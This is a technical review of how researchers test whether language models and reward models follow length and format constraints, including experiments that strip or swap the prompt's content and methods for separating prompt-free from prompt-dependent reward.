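# Testing instruction following with empty prompts

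## What is being separated, and why empty the prompt?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements in a prompt, including those on the form of the answer, such as its length, its layout, and the words it must include or avoid. Researchers usually measure it by adding a requirement on form to an ordinary question and checking whether the answer meets it. A few have instead kept the requirement and removed the question, so that the model receives an instruction like "use 80 words or less" with no topic to write about. These tests have produced little direct evidence, mostly about length, but the reasons for trying them also apply to other requirements on form.

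### One request, two parts

In the request "Explain photosynthesis in 80 words or less," the words "explain photosynthesis" are the content, meaning what the prompt asks about or asks for. The words "in 80 words or less" are a constraint, a requirement on the form of the response that anyone could state without naming a topic. Adherence means that the response satisfies the constraint, even if it is otherwise nonsense.

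*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same split formally. A prompt combines a content request x with a constraint wording w, the model M produces a response y = M(x, w), and a checker V returns 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. For an exact word count n, V(y) = 1 when y has n words. V takes only y as input, but y depends on both x and w, so a score that seems to measure only constraint following also depends on the content request.

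Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis request in 140 words. It may not understand the subject well enough to tell which sentences it could cut. It may be ignoring the limit, in which case it would have written the same 140 words without one. It may be trading one part of the request against the other, giving the limit some weight but a full explanation more. Or it may just have miscounted. The output and its score of zero for adherence are the same in every case, but the remedies would be quite different.

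On large tasks, following a length limit can make a model leave out important content. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty models to turn long packets of documents into military planning briefs, and graded each brief against a list of points that experts thought it should cover. With a 3,000-word limit in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and scored 0.485 out of 1. Without the limit, it averaged 7,084 words and scored 0.562. Eighteen of the twenty models scored higher without the limit. Astra is the clearest case because the graders discarded anything past 3,000 words and none of its limited briefs ran that long, so its lower score reflects what it left out, not what the graders cut.

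### Reward models and preference pairs

The same problem arises earlier, in training. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict human preference. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one that people chose and one they rejected. They can then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

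To get from scores to preferences, most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose A is a 75-word explanation of photosynthesis with a score of 2, and B is a 140-word one with a score of 1. The difference of 1 gives A a probability of about 0.73 of being chosen. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, and equal scores would give 0.5. In training, the loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the response people chose. If they chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If they chose B, it is about 1.31, and the training step changes the scores considerably more, raising B's and lowering A's.

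Each response gets one number and each pair gets one label. If people chose A, the label doesn't show whether they preferred it because it kept to 80 words or because it explained the subject better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but a response's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen reference copy.

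### Why length comes first

Length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher whatever their quality. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted an ordinary reward model's scores for 4,000 responses against their length, and found that scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder, which correlates with the quality a reward model is supposed to learn but is much easier to learn. For example, the people who label the data may prefer longer answers.

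The training data make this shortcut possible. In one set of 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, the chosen response was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083. In the other 223, the two responses differed by fewer than ten words. Always choosing the longer response would beat guessing on this set without using the prompts.

Length is a natural constraint to test first because a program can check it by counting and models are already sensitive to it. If sensitivity to a constraint were enough to make models follow it, they should follow instructions about length.

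A bias towards length does not seem to be enough for a reward model to follow length instructions. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave length-biased reward models pairs of responses with similar meanings, only one of which met a length limit in the prompt. The models preferred that response about half the time, which is roughly chance. This is not very surprising, because a length bias is the same for every prompt, whereas following a length instruction requires the preference to reverse when the prompt changes from "80 words or less" to "80 words or more".

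Models that write text show a related gap. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to count the words in their own earlier outputs, but this mostly didn't make them better at writing to a requested length. On a 100-point length score, one model went from 46.0 to 46.8 and another from 40.9 to 40.7. The counting practice helped only when further training directly rewarded the right length. The researchers suspect that such rewards, used alone, entangle length with meaning, because every update acts on the whole response at once. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

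### Limits added to real questions

The obvious way to study a length constraint is to keep a prompt's content and add a limit before it. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, using two established benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, in which a strong model judges answers to general requests. They began each prompt with a sentence that set a maximum number of words for the answer. Each maximum was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models of the time had given to the same prompt without a limit. This made the limits tight, but at least one good model had already answered within them. The modified benchmarks contained 802 prompts from AlpacaEval and 240 from MT-Bench.

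Scoring partly separated the length limit from the content of the request. A program counted the words, excluding punctuation, and any answer over the limit automatically lost its comparison. If an answer was within the limit, GPT-4 compared it with the shortest of the three earlier answers and was shown only the original prompt, without the limit.

The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the length limit on 49.3% of the AlpacaEval prompts and 44.2% of the MT-Bench prompts, but it did not ignore the limits. When it answered the AlpacaEval prompts with no limit stated, 77.1% of its answers were longer than the limit would have allowed, and the average length was 277 words. With the limit stated, the average fell to 187 words. These data can't show whether the model still exceeded the limit so often because it counted badly or because it tended to give fuller answers.

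Across models, better adherence also did not always come with higher quality. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Meta, exceeded the limit on only 7.0% of the AlpacaEval prompts but won 22.5% of its comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2% even though each of its overruns counted as a loss.

To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues proposed Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, or LIFT (2024), which makes two new preference pairs from an existing one by adding length limits to its prompt. One limit is loose enough for both responses, so the original preference stands. The other falls between the two lengths, so only the shorter response meets it. If people had preferred the longer response, the labels swap and it becomes the rejected one. Training with DPO on the old and new pairs together greatly reduced length violations. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters broke the AlpacaEval limits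 65.8% of the time after ordinary DPO and 7.1% of the time after DPO with the LIFT data. Its win rate also rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, although a good part of that must come from no longer losing automatically for breaking the limit. The swapped pairs are worrying because they teach a model to respect the limit by marking down an answer that people thought was better, with the content request still in the prompt.

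### Where current models stand

Those figures are two years old, which is old for this field. The *MA-Bench* briefs give a rough counterpart for newer models. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, 255 of 540 briefs (47%) exceeded the prompt's 3,000-word limit. The rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went over in 27 of 30 briefs and its Claude Fable 5.1 in 39 of 50, though a content filter stopped nine of Fable's briefs partway. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs, and four other models also never exceeded it.

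In October 2026, some of the strongest models available still exceeded a plainly stated word limit most of the time, on a task where other models never did. The 47% figure doesn't show a lack of progress since GPT-4 Turbo, because these were long documents with twelve required sections, not short answers to general questions. The prompt also said that text past 3,000 words would not count, so the only penalty for running over was losing the end of the brief.

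Models find exact length targets harder to meet than upper limits. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 models out of 100 on each kind, and 19 of them scored above 90 on "at most" limits while 23 scored below 60 on "equal to" targets. These scores give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't rates of adherence, and some of the limits ran to 8,192 words, which many models would never have reached. Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time under the plainest wording, but the average error over all answers was only 0.71 of a word, which looks much more like miscounting than ignoring the instruction.

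Length may also be harder than the average constraint. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested fifteen models on 36 types of constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing a set number of paragraphs. The models met a single constraint about 71% of the time. The tasks and models differ too much from those behind the word-count results for a strict comparison.

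### Taking the content away

All of these tests of written answers leave a topic in the prompt, and with it the ambiguity of the 140-word answer. The alternative is to remove the content and keep the constraint, which reduces the photosynthesis request to "in 80 words or less". There is then no subject the model might not know and no explanation it would have to cut short, so a failure should be better evidence of how it handles the limit itself. Cai and colleagues built training data for reward models this way, replacing the question with the literal words "empty prompt". They write that the data "isolates length instructions from other semantic content", though this is true only of the prompts, since the responses in those pairs are still about something.

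## How is a constraint attached to an empty prompt?

Cai and colleagues started with ordinary questions and added the words "empty prompt" only at the last step. They took the English conversations in OpenAssistant and kept only the first turn of each, meaning the user's opening request and the competing replies to it. People had already ranked the replies. The best reply (rank 0) became the chosen response, and the runner-up (rank 1) became the rejected response. The rejected response may still be a decent answer, so the difference in quality within a pair can be small.

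They set aside 10% of the pairs for evaluation. Of the rest, they used 30% to fine-tune base models, which had only learned to continue text, and 70% to train reward models. They skipped fine-tuning for models that already had an instruction-tuned version. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* drew its 3,200 pairs from the same collection in a similar way, so the evaluation share is probably only a few hundred pairs. Differences of two or three percentage points between reward models could easily be due to chance.

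### Adding the limit

The length limit goes before the request as one of two fixed sentences, "Answer the following instruction using N words or less" or the same sentence ending in "or more". The "or less" version comes from LIFT (2024), which skips any pair whose responses differ in length by fewer than ten words and picks N at random between the two lengths. Cai and colleagues added minimum lengths, which LIFT (2024) lacks, with the "or more" sentence and called the result LIFT-plus.

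LIFT-plus also keeps the loose limits that both responses satisfy, but for the experiment with empty prompts, Cai and colleagues kept only the examples in which exactly one response complies. A reward model can learn to ignore a limit that both responses meet, because it never determines which response wins.

### Three training sets from the same pairs

Take a question about photosynthesis with one response of 40 words and another of 120, and set N at 80. Under "80 words or less" only the 40-word response complies, and under "80 words or more" only the 120-word one does. Suppose people preferred the 120-word response. The pair then yields one example for each of three training sets:

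| Training set | Limit | Rest of the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 80 words or less | the photosynthesis question | 40 words | 120 words |
| Agreeing | 80 words or more | the photosynthesis question | 120 words | 40 words |
| Constraint-only | 80 words or more | "empty prompt" | 120 words | 40 words |

The limit overrides the human preference in the reversed set, but favours the response that people preferred in the agreeing set. The constraint-only set is the agreeing set with the question replaced by the words "empty prompt". If people had preferred the 40-word response, "or more" would have produced the reversed example, and "or less" would have produced the other two.

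The agreeing and constraint-only sets have identical limits, responses and labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompt's content. The reversed set has a different mix of limits. Because people usually preferred the longer response, most agreeing examples use "or more" and most reversed ones use "or less". With the proportions in the 3,200-pair sample, about 64% of constraint-only prompts would set a minimum length. A reward model could get all of those right through the usual bias towards long responses alone.

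A reward model could also do well on the constraint-only set by ignoring the prompt and predicting perfectly which response people prefer, since the complying response is always the one they chose. The reward models in these experiments are nowhere near that good. A bigger problem is that a reward model can get every example right without using the number in the constraint. N always falls between the lengths of the two responses, so choosing the shorter response for "less" and the longer one for "more" always works, whether N is 50 or 110.

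Cai and colleagues trained each reward model on one of these sets along with the ordinary pairs, so that it would still learn to judge answers. For a model trained on constraint-only prompts, the training data therefore includes questions and constraints, but never both in the same prompt.

### Two tests with ordinary questions

In the held-out pairs, too, the chosen response is longer 59.78% of the time. To remove this bias from the test, Cai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the responses.

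For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of the chosen response, with similar meaning but different lengths. It then expanded the rejected response to make it longer than one of these versions, and separately compressed it to make it shorter than the other. For example, a 60-word chosen version might be paired with a 90-word rejected version, and a 100-word chosen version with a 70-word rejected version. Each original pair becomes two, and a reward model that always scores the longer response higher gets exactly one of them right. Quality accuracy is the share of these length-balanced pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher.

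A program checked the lengths, because GPT-4o does not reliably produce responses of a requested length, and GPT-4o checked the meaning. For the meaning check, GPT-4o was prompted to pick which of two responses follows the instruction better and has higher overall quality, or to judge them equal. This tests for equal quality more than equal meaning, so two quite different answers could pass.

The length test reuses the two versions of the chosen response and adds a word limit before the original question, set between the two versions' lengths. Length accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model prefers the version that complies, such as the 60-word one when the limit is "80 words or less". Length-biased reward models scored about half. Cai and colleagues describe only an "or less" case, but the set presumably includes minimum lengths as well, because these models would have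 scored well below half if the shorter version were always the correct choice.

Every prompt in the length test contains a real question, and the words "empty prompt" appear only in training. For a reward model trained on the constraint-only set, length accuracy therefore measures whether a preference learned from limits with no topic carries over to limits on real questions. It largely did, with scores of about 86% to 91%. But N again lies between the two lengths, so the same rule about "less" and "more" would also produce a perfect score here. Cai and colleagues also ran a test that varies N while keeping the responses fixed, but only on other reward models.

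To check the rewriting, 20 volunteers each judged 10 random pairs from the quality set, with instructions to ignore length and format. They agreed with the labels in 181 of 200 judgments (90.5%, with a sampling margin of about four points either way), which is good support for the quality set. The volunteers did not judge the length set, where the question is whether two versions of the same response are equally good. The only evidence that they are is GPT-4o's check of its own rewrites.

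### What stays in an "empty" prompt

With the phrase added, the whole prompt reads "Answer the following instruction using 80 words or more. empty prompt". Taken literally, "empty prompt" is the instruction, so 80 words about empty prompts would be a fair response. This probably does little harm in training a reward model, because the phrase is the same in every constraint-only example and can't help distinguish the preferred response from the other. But a text generator that wasn't trained on the phrase could well treat it as a topic.

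A blank string avoids the stray words, but the sentence before it still refers to an instruction that is now missing. Chat models also receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper whose markers show who is speaking and where the message begins and ends. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates for two model families. The LLaDA-8B template contains only markers, but the Dream-7B template also includes the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", so Dream receives some English text before even a blank message.

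Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, dropped the chat template to see what models generate with as little prompting as possible. With the template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted. They used 36 short openings that name no topic, from "Actually," to bare punctuation. They tested only open models, because a company's online service may add instructions that researchers can't see. This approach comes closer to an empty prompt, but it doesn't suit tests of constraints very well. Without the template, a model continues a text instead of answering a user, so "use 80 words or less" is no longer clearly an instruction.

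Researchers have the most experience with placeholders such as "N/A", though they use them for a different purpose. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, wanted to measure how far GPT-3 leaned towards one answer whatever the input. They gave it two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and then "N/A" in place of a third. Without any bias, GPT-3 would have put the probability of "Positive" at 50%, but it put it at 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided the probability of each label by its probability on the content-free input:

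corrected score(label) = P(label | review) / P(label | "N/A").

If GPT-3 rates a review 60% positive and 40% negative, the scores then become 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

The choice of placeholder affected accuracy considerably. On film reviews with one labelled example, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 74.2% with "N/A", 72.9% with an empty string and 69.1% with the word "the". A string of random letters gave 79.3%, and "the man.", which has some content, gave 79.4%. For their main results, Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", the empty string and a marker that stands for a hidden word, which gave 79.0% on this task. *RBCorr* (2026) still includes this method in its comparison, with the same three inputs.

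Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting an open model, GPT-J, with "N/A" biased its answers on sentiment tasks towards "positive". A single random English word worked better overall, but random words can also carry a topic. When the words came from a collection of tweets for detecting hate speech, GPT-J gave the label "hate" a probability of 0.95, whereas words from English at large did not favour any label.

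Meaningless inputs also differ in how much they resemble ordinary text. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to write some and scored how well an answer beginning "It is about" would follow each one. "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996, while a row of slashes scored 0.0008.

When a task compares two texts, a placeholder can take on meaning from the comparison. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) used a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model leaned towards yes, which they attributed to the two texts being identical. A reward model also takes two texts, a prompt and a response, so an odd phrase in the prompt might affect which response seems to fit it.

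Zhou and colleagues replaced content-free inputs with a batch of real ones and averaged the model's scores over the batch. A similar method for constraints would attach the same limit to many different questions and average the results. This would reduce the effect of any one topic, but every prompt would still have content competing with the limit.

A generic request keeps the task in the prompt and removes only the subject. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) used eight such requests and sampled 50 answers to each, to see how often a model settled on the same topic. A length limit makes more sense on a generic request than on "N/A", but the model still has to pick a subject and may pick one that is easy to cover at the required length. Reward models don't pick a subject, because they score a response that already exists. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored the same responses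 with their own prompts, one fixed generic instruction, paraphrases, and prompts that belonged to other responses.

A test can also replace the prompt with one from another item instead of removing it. For example, a reward model might score two explanations of photosynthesis as responses to a request for a pasta recipe. This works only for reward models, because a text generator would write the recipe. Both explanations are off topic, but if that lowers their scores equally, the difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry preference. Cai and colleagues tried random prompts like this and the words "empty prompt", with no limit attached to either, to find out how much a reward model's preference depends on the prompt.

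## What do reward models prefer when the prompt is emptied?

Reward models mostly prefer the same response they preferred with the original prompt. Cai and colleagues trained six reward models on ordinary preference pairs, with no length limits in the data. Each model then scored the held-out pairs with their original prompts, with every prompt replaced by "empty prompt", and with each prompt swapped for one from another pair.

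In the table, accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the response people chose. Agreement is the percentage in which it gave the higher score to the same response as it did with the original prompt. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model built on | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, emptied | Accuracy, swapped | Agreement, emptied | Agreement, swapped |
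|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.3 | 60.1 | 61.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Five of the six models were slightly more accurate with the prompt emptied than with the original prompt. The differences could be due to chance, because the percentages are consistent with an evaluation set of 368 pairs, which would give each accuracy a margin of error of about five points either way. The models were also not very accurate with the original prompts. Three of the six scored below the 59.8% they would have scored by always choosing the longer response.

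Emptying the prompt changed which response Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct preferred in about 29 pairs. Going by the two accuracies, the model switched from the response people had rejected to the one they had chosen in about 19 of those pairs, and the other way in about 10. So the real prompts affected this model's preferences but didn't improve them.

### How much of this is length

Cai and colleagues put the agreement down largely to length bias. With all three kinds of prompt, scores rose with length in roughly a straight line. They also sorted the pairs by how many words longer or shorter the chosen response was than the rejected one, and measured accuracy with the original prompts in each group:

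| Chosen response's length compared with the rejected one | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 100 words shorter | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 50 to 100 shorter | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| up to 50 shorter | 39% | 30% | 40% |
| up to 50 longer | 84% | 82% | 68% |
| 50 to 100 longer | 90% | 92% | 80% |
| at least 100 longer | 96% | 88% | 88% |

The two groups with the shortest chosen responses seem to contain only 33 pairs each, so the 9% is probably 3 pairs out of 33. The pattern is still clear in all three models. Based on the percentages, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct preferred the longer response in about 84% of all pairs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in about 82% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in about 75%.

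Changing the prompt leaves the length of the responses as it was, so a length bias produces agreement on its own.

Length can't explain all of the agreement. If only the difference in length had carried over, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's preferences would have matched its earlier ones in about three quarters of pairs, but they matched in 92%. The remaining agreement must come from other features of the responses, such as their layout, fluency or factual accuracy.

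Newer reward models don't all favour long responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models preferred the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected. With an emptied prompt, these models might well favour the shorter response.

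### Does agreement mean that the models ignore the prompt?

Cai and colleagues conclude that the preferences of their models "are not primarily driven by the prompts". That conclusion is fair for these pairs, but it doesn't show that the models can't use a prompt. People wrote both responses in a pair for the same prompt, so both are usually about the right subject, and relevance rarely decides between them. An explanation of photosynthesis also makes it fairly obvious what the question was. Even an excellent judge would usually prefer the same explanation with or without seeing the question.

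A better test uses responses whose ranking should change with the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and adds a prompt to suit each one. For a set of responses about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it could be right in at most half of the comparisons. Three models from Skywork, a family of open reward models, averaged 65% to 70%, so they must make some use of the prompt.

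Researchers have had much the same argument about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) recount in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points, even though the label depends on both sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording.

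Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise given to models trained on both sentences, and found that the models still used it. A model's success without an input shows that it can do without that input, not that it ignores the input when it is there. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports less reassuring results, finding that reliance on shortcuts that ignore part of the input varies with the task and the data.

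A model's failure when part of its input is missing can also mislead, because a shortcut in the data may depend on words from both the premise and the hypothesis. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) describes a case in which the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. A model that saw only the hypothesis got the label wrong. Adding one word from the premise, "camera", was enough to get it right, because the children near cameras in similar training examples were smiling.

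Cai and colleagues have stronger evidence than a hypothesis-only classifier provides, because they compared the same trained model with and without the prompt. But emptying or swapping prompts doesn't test a change that should make the other response win. Adding a length limit can change which response should win, and these models did no better than chance with one, so they seem to ignore length limits, whatever they do with the rest of the prompt.

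Another objection is that the models never saw the words "empty prompt" in training, so they might use ordinary prompts properly and rely on length only when the prompt is unfamiliar. The swapped prompts are ordinary text and gave similar results, so the odd phrase probably doesn't explain them. But a request for a pasta recipe followed by an explanation of photosynthesis is also unlike anything in the training data, so unfamiliarity could still be the cause.

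### Splitting the score in two

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a preference comes from the responses alone. When they replaced the real prompts with random ones in tests of a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, the gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values. They think ordinary training allows this because almost every pair has its own two responses, so a reward model can lower its loss by pushing each pair's scores apart without relating either response to the prompt.

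They write the score of response y to prompt x as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The prompt-free reward, r₂, is the same whatever the prompt. The prompt-related reward, r₁, is the rest. They work with the gap Δr between the two responses' scores, which splits into Δr₁ and Δr₂ in the same way. The prompt-free gap is the value of Δr₂ for which

E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = 1/2.

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a gap into a probability, and E averages over the prompts that could have produced these two responses. Subtracting the prompt-free gap should leave neither response with an advantage on average.

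Suppose a reward model scores a long explanation of photosynthesis 3 points higher than a short one when the prompt asks for detail, and 1 point lower when the prompt asks for a single sentence. If the two prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is the average, 1 point in favour of the long explanation. Subtracting this average leaves prompt-related gaps of 2 and −2. These correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the long explanation, which average to one half.

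The formula comes from two requirements in information theory. The prompt-related preference must carry no information about the prompt-free one, and the prompt-free preference must contain nothing that depends on the prompt. These alone also allow a useless solution in which r₁ always prefers the first response and r₂ always prefers the second. Mao and colleagues therefore also make the prompt-related preference as variable as possible, which gives the even split. A simple search finds the prompt-free gap for each pair without a second reward model.

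The average gives more weight to prompts more likely to have produced the two responses, so a request for a pasta recipe would get almost no weight. This avoids most of the strange combinations that come from emptying or swapping prompts. But if only one prompt could plausibly have produced the responses, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even if the model relied heavily on that prompt.

Mao and colleagues tested what the split captures by training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on altered versions of SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. In one version, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly in those pairs and fell in the others, as expected if the gap reflects a length bias.

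The other version is closer to a test of constraints. For a random half of the data, they added a copy of each pair with the labels swapped and an extra sentence in the prompt. The sentence asked for a response "as short as possible" if people had chosen the longer response, and "as long as possible" otherwise. A reward model can fit both the original and the copy only by using the prompt. With ordinary training, the prompt-free part came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, average accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training without the altered copies.

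Their remedy is to train first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and leave the others for later. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8% for the length-biased version and from 46.4% to 51.6% for the version with added sentences. The second gain doesn't show that the model learned to follow the added sentences, because the method prioritized the original pairs and RewardBench measures general accuracy.

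The method also helped on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, improving a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 72% to 82% and one built on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 66% to 75%. Gains this large suggest that prompt-free preferences harm ordinary training. Mao and colleagues caution that a score may not split neatly into a sum, so they use the split to choose training pairs rather than using the prompt-related part as a score.

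### Stronger models with the wrong prompt

If the 368 evaluation pairs are a tenth of the data, each of Cai and colleagues' reward models trained on only about 2,300 pairs. Published reward models train on far more, and their scores drop sharply when the prompt is wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six of them, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, on responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They scored each response with its own prompt and with four random wrong ones. The wrong prompts lowered the score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. The response's own prompt gave the highest score of the five in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

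They also replaced the responses with a stock reply that thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then won only about 20% of the time, so the models must have been responding to the match between prompt and response.

A reward model can give lower scores under the wrong prompt and still show the agreement that Cai and colleagues found, as long as both responses in a pair lose about the same amount. Comparing scores with human ratings among responses to the same prompt is more informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this using prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, with four rated responses each. With the real prompt, a response rated one standard deviation higher than another scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. With a generic instruction in place of the prompt, that figure fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, and two of the six models gave clearly lower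 scores to better-rated responses.

So these models' rankings depend on the prompt considerably more than the agreement figures from the smaller experiment suggest. The reversal may occur because better responses stick more closely to their own question and therefore fit a different prompt worse. On HelpSteer2, the link with human ratings also weakened but stayed positive in all six models. For Tulu-3, the model with the smallest penalty for a wrong prompt, it fell only from 0.30 to 0.23.

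The objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge it for the generic instruction. But random wrong prompts, which are at least ordinary requests, gave a similar range on HelpSteer, from −0.22 to 0.26.

A prompt can also raise or lower the scores of all its responses together, which comparing two responses to the same prompt can't detect. That shared part of the score can still be useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed much of it by subtracting the average score of other responses to the same prompt, then kept the top-scoring 30% of all the HelpSteer responses. Human raters had scored these responses 0.07 to 0.33 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the responses kept without the subtraction.

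### Preferences about format

A reward model's own preferences can override a prompt's requirements on format as well as length. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models can learn to favour a particular format. A language model trained with such a reward model may then write in that format even when the prompt requests a different one. They call this prompt-template bias and report that it causes trouble on some marginal samples, so it may be a narrower problem than length bias.

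The method estimates the bias as a separate term while the reward model trains, then uses that estimate to correct the scores during reinforcement learning. Combining it with existing corrections for length bias improved response quality further. This fits with the two biases being at least partly separate. If they are, removing a preference for long responses would not be enough to make a reward model favor the requested format.

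## What does a reward model learn from constraints with no topic?

Reward models can learn to prefer the response that meets a length limit from training prompts that contain the limit but no topic. Cai and colleagues trained four models on each of their three sets of limits. In the reversed set, the limit overrides the human preference. The constraint-only set is the agreeing set with the question removed from each prompt. The table gives each model's length accuracy in percent, first when trained only on ordinary pairs.

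| Reward model built on | Ordinary pairs only | With reversed set | With agreeing set | With constraint-only set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 52.4 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 51.8 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 51.9 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Average | 51.3 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

Removing the questions from the training prompts made almost no difference. The constraint-only set did slightly better than the agreeing set in three models and slightly worse in the fourth.

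To reach 89% on this test, the models must be using the limit, or at least some of its words. The first column shows that a model can't reach that figure by scoring longer responses higher. Judging which answer is better overall wouldn't help much, because the two responses are versions of the same one.

The ordinary pairs contain no limits, so this must have come from the constraint-only examples, which numbered at most a couple of thousand. Earlier instruction tuning wasn't necessary, since the two base models averaged 89.2% after constraint-only training and the two instruction-tuned models averaged 88.1%. All four had already been trained on ordinary text in which "less" and "more" appear many times, so the constraint-only training just had to connect those words to a preference.

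Every test prompt contains a real question, so the models also did not learn to check length only when the phrase "empty prompt" appears. They therefore did not need a topic to learn this check.

### How much could be chance

The test sizes below are rough estimates of the number of pairs, inferred from percentages that Cai and colleagues report to two decimal places.

The reported accuracies suggest how many pairs each test had, because each accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Base, for example, scored 88.78% on length after constraint-only training, which is 277 out of 312. Only about 3% of two-decimal percentages match a fraction of 312, yet seven of the twelve length accuracies after training do, and the other five match fractions of 311. A test twice as large would also fit, but only if all twelve counts of correct answers were even.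 Eleven of the twelve quality accuracies match fractions of 372 or 376, and the last is off by a hundredth of a percentage point. The inferred sizes vary slightly even between runs of the same model, so some runs may have used slightly different versions of a test.

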